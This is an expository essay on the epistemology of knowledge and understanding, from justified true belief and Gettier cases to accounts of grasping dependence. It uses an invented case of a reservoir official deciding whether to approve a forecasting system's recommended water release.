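# Understanding versus knowledge, and what a person must grasp to approve an action

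## Knowledge, understanding and approval: the basic terms

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related concepts such as belief, evidence and understanding. For much of the twentieth century, epistemologists worked mainly on what it takes to know a single fact, such as that the bank will be open on Saturday. Since the 1990s, a growing number have turned to understanding, which a person has when they see how an engine works or why a war broke out. They disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge, whether it has to be true, and whether one person can pass it on to another by telling them.

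The disagreement matters outside philosophy because many serious actions go ahead only if a particular person says yes. A surgeon needs the patient to say yes, and a dam operator may need an official to. The person who decides often knows much less than the person who recommends the action. Without some basic terms, it is hard even to ask how much the decider must know or understand before saying yes counts as approval.

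### Knowing that something is so

Propositional knowledge, also called knowing-that, is knowledge of a fact. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example "Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician." It distinguishes this kind of knowledge from acquaintance with a person or a place. Knowing that Vancouver is in Canada, for example, is different from knowing Vancouver.

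The standard starting point for explaining knowing-that has three conditions. A person knows that P, where P stands for any statement, if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. the person believes that P;
3. the person is justified in believing that P.

On the justified-true-belief (JTB) account, a person knows that P when P is true, the person believes P, and the belief is justified. The truth condition means that nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, so thinking P fairly likely is not enough. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and firmly believes, for no reason, that it will land tails, and it does, his belief is true, but hardly anyone would say that he knew.

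Justification in this sense is support from one's evidence. A person can have it without ever having argued for the belief, or being able to. Most people would not know how to defend their belief that five plus five equals ten, but they still know it. Likewise, someone whose job is to approve things may know something and be unable to give a colleague a good explanation of how they know it.

JTB is often called the "traditional" analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as something of a convenient fiction, since the account was spelled out mainly by its twentieth-century critics. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) undermined the account with two cases. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.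 Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true, and he had good evidence for it. Yet he did not know it, because his evidence was about Jones, while the coins in his own pocket made the belief true.

The case relies on two assumptions that Gettier states at the outset. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that if a person is justified in believing something and correctly deduces something else from it, they are justified in believing that too. Few philosophers have wanted to give up either assumption, so most conclude that JTB leaves something out.

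An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This handles Smith's case but not that of James, who looks across a park at what seems to be a dog. It is a robot, too lifelike to tell apart from a dog by sight, but a real dog lies hidden a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog there is true and reasonable, and arguably he did not infer it from anything, but he was lucky to be right. Philosophers have tried many other fourth conditions, and some have instead replaced the justification condition, for instance with a requirement that the belief come from a reliable process. None of these proposals has won wide acceptance, and this failure to find a solution is what people mean by the Gettier problem. Almost everyone did conclude, however, that a true belief, even a well-supported one, is not knowledge if it is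 true by the wrong sort of luck.

### How understanding came back

Weariness with that search is one reason philosophers returned to understanding, which was in a sense epistemology's original subject. The Greek word *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, is usually translated as "knowledge", but since the late 1970s several scholars of ancient philosophy have argued that "understanding" is closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person with *episteme* in Plato's sense has a systematic view of things and not just a stock of truths, and for Aristotle one must also grasp a thing's cause. Nobody is sure why later philosophers turned to isolated propositions. Ancient scepticism may have put even everyday beliefs in doubt, or the European wars of religion may have made it urgent to sort good claims to knowledge from bad ones. Interest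 in understanding revived at the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin (1996), in *Considered Judgment*, set out to rethink the goals of epistemology, and she argued in this period that the great achievements of science and art often aim at understanding and make little sense as collections of known facts. Linda Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, went back to Plato and Aristotle and proposed that what one understands is a structure, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character. Jonathan Kvanvig's argument began from the Gettier problem. As DePaul and Grimm (2007) summarize it in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, any fourth condition that excludes all the lucky cases will be so contorted that nobody has a reason to want it, so whatever is valuable in knowledge must come from some of its parts, such as true belief. Kvanvig thought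 that understanding needs no such condition and is valuable as a whole. DePaul and Grimm doubt that anyone ever expected each component of knowledge to add value of its own, which weakens the complaint about knowledge but not the claim that understanding is worth studying for itself.

### Kinds of understanding

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, following Kvanvig, sorts uses of "understand" by grammar. "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at 2pm" has a that-clause, and often means little more than that John knows about the meeting. Philosophers have found more to debate in uses where "understands" is followed by "why" or by the name of a subject matter.

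Knowing-why is knowledge that one thing happened because of another. For example, a cook may know that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions. On a view that Michael Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces to Aristotle, this knowledge is enough for her to understand why her eyes are watering. Philosophers who think understanding-why takes more would ask for some grasp of how the cause produces its effect, and few cooks could say how an onion makes anyone's eyes water. Prominent philosophers disagree about whether knowing-why and understanding-why are the same state. Hannon notes that French, German, Russian and Hebrew, among other languages, have separate words for knowing and understanding, but he rightly treats this as no more than suggestive, since languages also have pairs of words for the same thing.

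Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject or system, such as politics, the US Civil War or diesel engines. It differs from knowing many facts about the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook but understands very little. On most accounts, the student does not grasp how the facts are connected. The encyclopedia adds that the reverse, someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything, is much harder to imagine. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, finds a common idea in the various accounts, that the object of understanding is a complex whose parts depend on one another. A dependence relation is any relation by which one thing varies with or rests on another, and causation is the most familiar kind.

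"Grasping" is the usual word for the mental hold on such relations, but it is a metaphor that needs explaining. Many philosophers explain it as an ability. Grimm describes a person who knows from a reliable source that force equals mass times acceleration, but has no idea how the law works. Science teachers see students like this every year, who do well on test questions that reward memory and badly on those that ask them to apply the law to a new case. Understanding of this sort also comes in degrees. One mechanic can understand engines better than another, but it sounds odd to say that one person knows better than another that it is raining.

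Philosophers call a state factive if one can be in it only when its content is true. Knowledge is the standard example. Yet if a home team that is losing badly late in a match comes back to win, some people will still say that spectators "knew" it would lose. Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that the verb "know" is not factive, but even he accepts that the state of knowledge is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* point out. Most authors think understanding-why is factive too, since nobody can understand why something happened if it never did, or if they have the cause wrong. It is less clear whether objectual understanding is factive. Science gives us understanding of its subjects through models that contain deliberate distortions, and Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, concludes from this that such understanding cannot consist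 entirely of true beliefs. The distinction matters for somebody who must approve an action, because only a factive state guarantees that its content is true.

### Assent and approval

All these states concern a person's grasp of the facts. Approving an action is a further step, and people do it under very different conditions.

To assent to an action is to say yes to it, with or without grounds. A manager who signs the last form in the pile without reading it assents, and so does a clerk whose boss has told her to sign. (Philosophers also use "assent" in a different sense, for belief, as when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes believing that the sky is blue as assenting to a proposition.) Approval is narrower. To approve an action is to authorize it as one's own decision, on grounds that one holds. Medical ethicists have worked hardest on this difference, and the encyclopedia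 article *Informed Consent* states the central point, that a patient who authorizes a treatment does more than yield to the doctor's proposal or comply with it.

Belief and assent can each occur without the other. An official may be convinced that an action is right and still refuse to sign, out of fear for her job, or she may sign with no opinion about it. Between belief and assent is an attitude that the philosopher L. J. Cohen called acceptance, which Hannon explains when asking whether understanding requires belief. A person accepts a claim, in Cohen's sense, by adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not she feels it to be true. A defence lawyer may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Many people probably treat the advice of experts and machines this way at work, planning around it without ever asking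 themselves whether they believe it.

The definition of approval does not settle which grounds are sufficient. A person can sincerely hold "My adviser is nearly always right" as a ground for approving an action. It is an open question whether such a ground is enough, or whether the approver must grasp something about the action itself and its effects.

### An invented case: the reservoir

Suppose that at the end of winter, a reservoir above a small town is nearly full. A forecasting system that uses weather predictions and river measurements recommends releasing a large volume of water over the next two days, ahead of an expected storm. The gates stay shut unless one official approves the release. If she refuses and the storm comes, the reservoir may overfill and flood the town. If she approves and the storm misses, the town and the farms around it may run short of water by August.

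Real dams work much like this. RRFC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* explains that water managers at Lake Mendocino in northern California use improved forecasts to decide when to hold water and when to release it, given the risks of both drought and flood. A diagram from WSWC (2022), a body through which the western US states deal with water policy, shows forecasts and observed conditions going into a model, which produces a proposed release. The proposal then goes to an operator from the US Army Corps of Engineers before the final decision. Sonoma Water, the local agency, runs the forecasting tool every day and uses the results to make recommendations to the Corps. The invented official has less help, since the system's recommendation reaches her directly.

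Suppose that the release really is the best course. When she says yes, the official might be in any of these states:

- She only trusts the adviser. The system has a good name, or her agency's habit is to follow it, and she has no view of her own about this release.
- She knows that the release is best. She believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it, though the reason may be nothing more than the system's long record of being right.
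- She knows why it is best: because the storm would otherwise overfill the reservoir. She may have read this in a line of text under the recommendation.
- She grasps how the outcome depends on inflow and release. She can work out, at least roughly, what would happen if the storm brought half the rain, or if the gates opened a day late.

The dam's log would have the same entry in each case, with her name and the time. Her assent is also the same, so nobody could tell from it which state she was in.

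The boundaries between some of these states are not sharp. An official who trusts the system and, because of its record, comes to believe that this release is best may well know that it is, especially if knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source. An official who merely trusts the system has formed no such belief and is following a policy. People who know why something is so can also grasp the underlying dependence to different degrees. Philosophers who take understanding-why to be a form of knowledge will therefore see the difference between knowing why and understanding why as one of degree, while others see it as one of kind.

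A person can also be right by luck. Suppose the official does not rely on the system and instead checks the water level herself, on a gauge that had never failed her before. The gauge got stuck yesterday, but today's level happens to be the same, so she reads the right number, reasons correctly from it and concludes that the release is best. Her belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, but like Smith with his ten coins, she does not know that the release is best.

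## The child told why the house burned down: knowing why and understanding why

The dam official who reads one true line about the coming storm knows why the release is best, but it is less clear that she understands why. Philosophers who debate whether the two differ have mostly used the example of a young boy whose house burns down.

### The boy and the wiring

Duncan Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, imagines that faulty wiring has burned down a family's house. The father knows the cause and understands how it led to the fire. His son asks why the house burned down, and the father tells him. The boy believes his father, who is a reliable source, but he has no idea how wiring could set fire to anything. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows why his house burned down but does not understand why. In steps, the argument is:

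1. The boy knows that his house burned down because of faulty wiring, since this is true and he has it from a reliable source.
2. Anyone who knows that one thing happened because of another knows why it happened. So the boy knows why his house burned down.
3. Anyone who understands why something happened has some idea of how its cause could bring it about.
4. The boy has no such idea, so he does not understand why his house burned down.
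5. Knowing why and understanding why are therefore different states.

Someone who thinks knowing why and understanding why are the same must reject one of the first three steps or show that the conclusion covers less than it seems to.

The same point applies to adults. Suppose an adult who never studied chemistry sees litmus paper turn red, and a chemist tells her that it did so because it had been in acid. She can now correctly answer why the paper turned red, but she has no idea what acid does to the dye or why the result is red and not green. Bradford Skow (2016), in *Against Understanding (as a Condition on Explanation)*, holds that, in general, knowing the answer to a why-question is not enough for understanding why. He rejects the common idea that an explanation is whatever produces understanding, an idea philosophers of science have used to judge theories of explanation. If a person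 can have a complete and correct answer and still not understand, then a theory can't be faulted just because some of the answers it counts as explanations leave people puzzled.

### Understanding as knowledge of causes

The opposing view is that understanding why something happened is the same as knowing its cause. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, calls this the traditional view and quotes the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, who wrote that understanding takes not "some sort of superknowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Wesley Salmon held a similar view. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened is knowing a correct explanation of it. Hannon calls all these philosophers reductionists because they hold that understanding is only a kind of knowledge.

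Reductionists usually name Aristotle as their founder, which is only partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind a very demanding state, in which a person sees how what we observe can be deduced from first principles. He would hardly have said the boy was in that state, but the modern version requires much less.

An example from Grimm makes the modern version attractive. A father may know that his son has hives and is struggling to breathe, and that the son has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. He does not understand what is happening, and he seems to lack only the knowledge that the peanuts caused the reaction. Once a doctor tells him this, most people would say that he understands why his son is ill, even if he knows nothing about the immune system.

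The doctor's sentence has the same form as the one about the wiring, yet only the father seems to gain understanding from what he is told. Daniel Whiting's *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (2012) suggests an explanation. In one of his examples, his son comes in from the garden and tells him that the lettuces are failing because slugs are eating them. Whiting thinks he then understands why they are failing, though his son did all the investigating. He also agrees with Pritchard that the boy in the fire case doesn't understand why the house burned down, and attributes this partly to missing background beliefs. Anyone who gardens knows what slugs do to lettuces, and most parents have heard of allergies, but the boy knows nothing that would connect the wiring to the fire.

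This helps reductionists, since background beliefs are things a person can know. Perhaps the boy just needs to know more. Insa Lawler's account in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements* (2018) fits this idea. She holds that knowing why something happened requires only the information that it depended on something else in a way that explains it. Understanding why also requires information about the facts or principles that establish the connection. The boy's father could supply some of this by telling him that the damaged wire got hot and that the heat set fire to the wood in the wall. A boy who has been near a stove knows that hot things can burn other things, so he would probably now understand something about the fire.

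But adding facts probably doesn't always work. A boy with a good memory could learn ten sentences about current, heat and timber and have no more idea than before of how they fit together. Grimm mentions a lesson that Paul Boghossian drew from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too but still does not draw the conclusion, and Achilles can go on adding premises forever. At some point the Tortoise has to see for himself that the conclusion follows. Boghossian was writing about insight into necessary truths, but the boy seems to be in much the same position.

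### Two ways of knowing a cause

Grimm's own solution keeps the traditional view but changes its account of what is known. He starts from arithmetic. Someone who reads off a calculator that 207 plus 86 is 293 knows a truth that could not have been otherwise, but she doesn't thereby see that it couldn't. Hearing from a mathematician that the sum is necessarily true wouldn't help her see this, because she would be taking that claim on trust too.

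Grimm thinks there are likewise two ways to know a cause. The boy can simply accept what his father says and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he can see how the wiring and the fire are related, and so realize that, other things being equal, the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. Grimm counts this second state as knowledge too, but knowledge of the relation itself rather than of a proposition about it. If he is right, Pritchard's argument shows only that understanding differs from the first way of knowing a cause. Hannon agrees that the argument is too narrow to show that understanding cannot be reduced to any type of knowledge.

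In *Knowledge and understanding* (2014), Pritchard rejects both Grimm's version and the older one, and proposes that understanding is a cognitive achievement, roughly a success that a person owes to their own intellectual abilities. Perhaps his strongest criticism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is of the comparison with arithmetic. People can see by reason alone that a sum must come out as it does, but they can't find out that way that bad wiring starts fires. This is true, but Grimm had already said that his account of causes does not depend on his account of mathematics, so the criticism deprives him of little more than an illustration.

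Grimm faces a more awkward problem. The boy can easily work out that without the fault there would have been no fire. This more or less follows from the word "because", so any child who knows the word can infer it without learning anything about wires. If that is all it takes to see how the wiring and the fire are related, then nearly everyone who believes a causal claim has some understanding, and the second way of knowing a cause hardly differs from the first.

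Grimm anticipates this and accepts it. Perhaps, he says, nobody can really believe that one thing caused another without grasping that a change in the first would have made a difference to the second. A boy who didn't grasp even that might be parroting his father's words, or might believe only that whatever his father just said is true. In either case he would not know that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the first step of Pritchard's argument would be false. Grimm doesn't settle whether such a belief requires this grasp, but if it does, knowing the cause always involves some understanding.

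This objection works well if the boy is three and may not know what wiring is, but it is much weaker if he is nine. A boy of nine knows that wires run through the walls and carry electricity to the lamps, and he knows what "faulty" means. He surely believes what his father told him, yet he can still have no idea how a wire could start a fire. The adult with the litmus paper also believes that the acid turned it red. So Pritchard can keep his first step by making the boy a little older. But the older boy does grasp that there would have been no fire without the fault, and it is still open to dispute whether grasping so little is understanding at all.

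### A little understanding, or none

Grimm argues that even knowledge like the boy's counts as some understanding, and his example is a cook whose eyes water when she chops onions. Unlike her, a chemist knows that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds into the air. The chemist can therefore say that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm thinks the chemist understands more than the cook, but that the cook understands something. He would likewise say that a fire chief understands more than the boy, but that the boy understands something.

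He also warns that if the cook doesn't understand why her eyes are watering unless she can describe the chemistry, it is hard to see why the chemistry should be enough. One could ask how sulphur compounds irritate an eye, and keep asking until the answers were in terms of basic physics. By that standard, hardly anyone understands why their eyes water, or why a cup of coffee spilled when someone bumped the table.

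That is a good reason not to demand the whole mechanism, but Pritchard asks only for some idea of how the cause could produce the effect. The cook chopping onions is still a problem for him, because she seems to have no idea how onions sting, and most people would say that she understands why her eyes are watering. She knows from experience that chopping carrots doesn't make her cry and that her eyes clear when she puts the onions away. She can also rule out the time of day and the colour of her shirt. So she can answer a fair number of questions about what would happen if things were different, while the boy can answer only the one implied by the word "because". If that is why people credit her with understanding and hesitate over him, then knowing a mechanism is one good way to get such answers but not the only one. This fits the view that grasping is an ability.

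J. Adam Carter and Emma C. Gordon make a related point in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. They describe a woman called Lauren who has to work out why M-theory, a theory in fundamental physics, needs eleven dimensions, and why her tumble-dryer has stopped. The first takes a great deal of ability, while the second takes almost none, because the dryer is unplugged. Carter and Gordon think she can understand both, and that anyone who denies that she understands why the dryer stopped is making understanding too intellectual and would have to reject many ordinary claims to understanding.

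They are arguing against Pritchard's view that understanding why always means overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability, and the dryer example seems decisive against that view. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about the fire. Lauren knows that a dryer runs on electricity that comes through the plug, so she has a good idea of how unplugging it would stop it. Her understanding is easy because she already had that idea, whereas the boy has no corresponding idea about wiring.

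Another of Carter and Gordon's characters, Forrest, is closer to the boy. He is a fire officer with a few weeks' experience, not especially bright, who looks over a burned house and immediately spots the faulty wiring, which his training covered in the first few days. He can say almost nothing about it except that faulty wiring causes fires. Carter and Gordon compare him with a scientist who has studied the light from the flames and the chemistry of the site. They conclude that both understand why the house burned down, though the scientist understands it much more richly. If Forrest understands, it is hard to say that the boy's condition is wholly different. Forrest can recognize the same fault in the next house and the boy can't, but that looks like a difference of degree.

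Paulina Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the plainest form of reductionism, that knowledge is all there is to understanding. Michele Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, states Sliwa's position as the claim that one understands why something is so if and only if one has enough knowledge of why it is so. This allows a reductionist two replies to Pritchard, both of which appeal only to knowledge. She can say that the boy has a little knowledge of why the house burned down and so understands a little, or she can agree that he does not understand and say that this is because he doesn't yet know enough.

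Whether this works depends on what "amount" means. The fire chief seems to know more than the boy about why the house burned down. But if the amount is a number of facts, the boy who memorized ten sentences has plenty of it and may still understand almost nothing. If it also includes how well a person can use those facts, the reductionist has included the very thing that her opponents say is missing. Khalifa comes close to doing this when, as Hannon reports, he explains grasping as an ability to evaluate explanations reliably. If a neighbour says that lightning caused the fire, the boy can ask which of the two adults is more trustworthy, but he cannot evaluate the explanations themselves.

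So the reply that understanding comes in degrees does refute the idea of a sharp line between the boy and the chief, but it does not show that the boy could catch up just by accepting more sentences. Pritchard may have been wrong to say that the boy understands nothing, but he was right that a person can know the correct answer to a why-question and still be able to do very little with it.

### "Do it, because of X"

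An approver usually hears a reason for acting, which isn't quite the same as a cause. The coming storm makes the release the best course, but not in the way that bad wiring causes a fire. Similarly, St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, and although his benevolence did not exactly cause his goodness, his goodness depended on it. Grimm is willing to count any such dependence as a cause in a broad sense, so his account also covers reasons for acting.

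The official at the dam has a one-line reason, "Because the storm would otherwise overfill the reservoir." Like the news about the slugs, that line is enough to give her some understanding of why she should open the gates, since anyone who has run a bath knows how adding water can overfill something.

Suppose instead that the line reads "because the ground upstream is saturated". Ground already full of water can't soak up more rain, so most of the storm's water would run off into the river and down to the dam. If the official has never thought about this, she is in the boy's position. She can write the reason in the log and repeat it to the mayor, and it will be true.

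Knowing the reason still helps her. If she later reads that the ground upstream is dry after all, she knows that the reason no longer holds and that she should ask again before opening the gates. She wouldn't have known that from a bare instruction to release the water. But suppose she reads instead that the ground has frozen hard overnight. Hard-frozen ground also absorbs very little rain, so the case for the release is about as strong as before. She can't tell this, for the same reason that the cook can't say which other vegetables would make her cry. She might cancel a release the town needs, or go ahead without realizing there was anything to check.

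Her lack of understanding also matters to other people. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, argues that we have the concept of understanding why because it helps us identify good explainers. If the town council asks the official why she opened the gates, she can say that the ground was saturated, but she will have to send them to someone else if they ask why saturated ground was a reason to open them.

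## The mechanic and the engine: grasping how things depend on one another

A good car mechanic can say what will change in an engine if she replaces one part and what will stay the same, something the official could not do with her line about saturated ground. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mechanics who understand engines can also make sense of engines they have never come across. Several philosophers think "grasping" is this sort of ability.

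Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare a mechanic with a novice driver. The driver knows that she should pull over if the temperature gauge goes into the red, which is a good rule and may save her engine. The mechanic knows that fluid circulates through the engine to keep it cool, that the radiator cools the fluid, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. So she can work out that a new radiator will not help if the thermostat is stuck shut, because the hot fluid never reaches the radiator. If someone brings her an old air-cooled engine, with no radiator or cooling fluid, she still knows that the heat has to leave somehow, and she looks for the fan.

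### What depends on what

The mechanic grasps dependence relations, which are more than correlations. The engine's temperature and the gauge reading rise together, but the reading depends on the temperature, not the reverse. Someone who knew only that they rise together might disconnect the gauge and expect the engine to cool. Lynch, in *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, uses an example from Plato in which a thing is holy if and only if the gods love it. A person could check any number of holy things and still not know whether the gods love them because they are holy or they are holy because the gods love them. Lynch argues that she does not understand what holiness is until she knows which depends on which.

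Not all dependence is causal. In chess, moving a bishop causes it to change position. It may follow logically that a pawn can now take it, and the bishop could go to that square only because the rules define it as a piece that moves diagonally. Grimm borrows another example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but it seems wrong to say that his death caused her to become one in the way that a stuck thermostat causes overheating. In the dam example, opening the gates causes the river to rise, while the official's yes counts as an authorization only because her agency's rules make it one.

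The philosopher John Greco warns against confusing a thing with the representation we use to understand it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver who looks at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel, not about the gauge. Dellsén similarly warns in *Beyond Explanation* that someone can understand the phlogiston theory of heat perfectly and still have only a limited understanding of heat, because the theory is badly wrong. Likewise, an official who knows every screen of the forecasting system may understand the software very well but still know very little about how the river works.

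### Maps that move

Many accounts of grasping rely on a question that the philosopher James Woodward drew attention to, "What if things had been different?" Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, imagines a woman in a coffee shop whose knee nudges the table, spilling her cup. A customer who understands why it spilled can pick out the nudge from other factors, such as the music, the time of day and the colour of the cup. Grimm draws this as a causal map, an idea he takes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues. Each factor is a variable that can take different values, and an arrow runs to the spill from the knee but not from the music. The missing arrow matters too, because a person who understands the spill knows that a different song would not have prevented it.

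A very small map of the overheating engine might look like this:

thermostat → flow of fluid → engine temperature → gauge reading

A change at the thermostat can affect everything to its right. A change in the gauge affects nothing to its left.

Suppose an expert gives this map to someone who accepts it on his authority. Grimm thinks she does not yet understand the engine. He calls the map "mobile" because its variables are like blanks that different values can fill. To grasp it properly, her mind must be mobile too, able to anticipate whether and how changing one value will change the others. Grimm extends this to whole subjects, so that someone who understands the US House of Representatives can follow how bills, amendments, committees and leaders depend on one another. He thinks understanding a subject differs only in degree from understanding why a cup spilled, whereas Kvanvig and Pritchard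 treat understanding a subject, which they call objectual understanding, as something separate.

The step from a mobile map to a mobile mind is a little quick, because a person with a good memory could answer many what-if questions correctly by learning a list of the map's consequences, without moving anything on the map. Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, describes someone like this, who solves another person's urgent problem by reciting a solution he has heard. The person he helped may say that he understands the matter, but she would take it back on learning that he had only passed the words on. So what-if questions are a good test only when the person could not have prepared the answers, which is why an unfamiliar engine is a better test of a mechanic than the one she trained on.

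### Hills's six abilities

The most detailed list of what a person who grasps a reason can do comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who calls the whole set "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sets it out in full. Let p be the fact that needs explaining, say that the engine overheated, and let q be the reason, that the thermostat stuck shut. Someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances she can:

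1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p, or that probably p;
4. conclude from q\*, which is similar to q but not the same, that p\*, or that probably p\*;
5. give q as the right explanation when she learns that p;
6. give q\* as the right explanation when she learns that p\*.

An apprentice who had memorized the explanation of one breakdown could fake some of these by naming its cause, but he would find the items with asterisks much harder to fake. The list also separates predicting from diagnosing. A mechanic may know what a stuck thermostat will do and still be slow to suspect one when an overheated engine comes in. The official at the dam mainly has to predict, while an investigator after a flood would mainly have to diagnose.

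Hills means the list to cover reasons as well as causes. Her example is a person who believes, because someone told them, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but who has only a vague sense of how the two claims are related.

Lynch adds an ability not on the list, knowing what to ask. Socrates said he knew very little, but he was extremely good at asking questions, and Lynch thinks this came from seeing how things connect. Experts can often add to their understanding because they know which question new information raises. This ability is important for an approver because much of her job is deciding whether to ask anything before she signs.

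Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, offers an alternative to explaining grasping by what-if reasoning. He proposes that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognize instances of it. Forrest, the new fire officer who spots bad wiring at a glance, does rather well on this test, and better than an official who can reason fluently about saturated ground but would not recognize it when standing on it. A good mechanic would pass both the recognition test and the what-if test, and each seems to pick up something that the other misses.

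### Is any of this special?

Some philosophers accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that this makes it different from knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. For example, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been green. In another of Sullivan's examples, which Morita discusses, a detective knows that a client's wife is having an affair because he can tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Khalifa similarly says that the abilities in understanding are "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test rival explanations and discard the bad ones.

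Morita replies that Sullivan has mixed up the abilities people use to know something with the abilities they gain by understanding it. He imagines a student, Alice, who reads in a chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and that this shape makes it polar, meaning that one side carries more negative charge than the other. Alice's teacher recommended the book and the reviews are good, so she knows why ammonia is polar. She then reads that the water molecule is bent. Her ability to judge textbooks doesn't enable her to infer from this shape that water is polar too, so she lacks Hills's fourth ability.

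Sullivan and Morita also disagree about a house fire. A fire marshal finds that old nine-volt batteries in a cardboard box started it, and the owner tells his young daughter. Sullivan thinks that anyone who knows this cause could also conclude that AA batteries would not have started the fire. Morita asks how anybody could infer that from the marshal's finding alone. An electrician could draw that conclusion because electricians already know that the terminals of a nine-volt battery sit side by side, where a bit of metal can easily bridge them, while those of an AA battery are at opposite ends. The daughter can know what caused the fire without knowing this.

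Hu, another reductionist, argues more subtly. He holds that knowing a cause requires grasping that it made a difference, which Grimm left open, and being able to rule out other candidates. For example, a child who knows that her toy car is moving because she pushed it can rule out her humming as the cause, and so can say that the car would have moved even if she had been silent. Knowing a cause therefore already brings some answers to what-if questions. Morita accepts this but thinks the answers come from having the concept of a cause, which the knower needed beforehand. Hu himself says that knowing the cause is not enough for a sophisticated understanding.

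Alice's case is a convincing objection to the view that the abilities on Hills's list come automatically with knowledge of the cause. It is a much weaker objection to Sullivan's claim that these abilities are ordinary. Inferring that a molecule is polar from its bent shape is just reasoning, and Morita allows that it may be the same kind of ability as the detective's. Sullivan and Khalifa are probably right that understanding needs no extra mental faculty. For someone who has to approve an action, though, it makes little difference whether the ability is special, so long as she has it.

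### How good the map has to be

Dellsén turns the idea of a map into a definition. A person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations it stands in. The model can be a drawing, a set of equations or anything else, as long as a key links its parts to parts of the phenomenon. It is inaccurate if it gets a dependence wrong, and less comprehensive if it leaves one out. The more accurate and comprehensive the model is overall, the more the person understands. Sometimes she can include more factors only by simplifying them, and Dellsén thinks she may understand more as a result.

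How much someone must grasp to count as understanding depends on the setting. Bachmann points out that a biology teacher may say a pupil understands evolution very well, but the same pupil would not impress a committee choosing a professor. On Bachmann's view, saying that someone understands means, roughly, that she knows some relevant facts and dependences and can use them to solve the problems that matter in that setting. For the official, those would be the problems that could come up before the gates close again.

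Dellsén's definition also allows for understanding without an explanation. Galileo argued that a falling body's acceleration does not depend on its mass. This does not explain why bodies fall, but people who follow his argument understand falling better because they have learned that acceleration and mass are independent.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that a scientist needs more than this. They use a standard pair of equations for a predator and its prey, such as lynx and hares:

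dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the density of hares and y the density of lynx, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. Hares breed at a natural rate α and lynx kill them at a rate β. The lynx population grows by δ for each hare eaten and dies off at a rate γ. A map with arrows would show that each population depends on the other. Someone could grasp this without knowing that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with an increase in hares always followed by an increase in lynx. Linnemann and Michels would therefore replace on-or-off arrows with variables that take many values and the functions that connect them. Dellsén could probably accept this easily, since he already counts these equations as part of a model once someone has interpreted their variables.

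Their other objection is that Dellsén leaves out scientists' knowledge of the limits of their models. In these equations, for example, hares multiply forever if there are no lynx, and no biologist would believe that. A layperson might grasp the same dependences without knowing that the model fails in this case. Linnemann and Michels would include such limits in the dependency model and count awareness of them towards a person's degree of understanding. This seems the more serious omission for anyone who acts on a model, because a person who doesn't know where the model fails will keep following it when it is wrong.

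### Levels and short descriptions

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a logic for reasoning exactly about degrees of understanding. In it, one can write that a person meets the first, second or nth standard for understanding why something is so, or that one person understands it better than another. Level 1 corresponds to knowing why, so the boy whose house burned down would presumably reach it. Level 2 is everyday understanding, which in Wei's earlier work required a further explanation of why the first one explains. Typical scientific understanding is at a higher level, and ideal understanding meets every finite standard.

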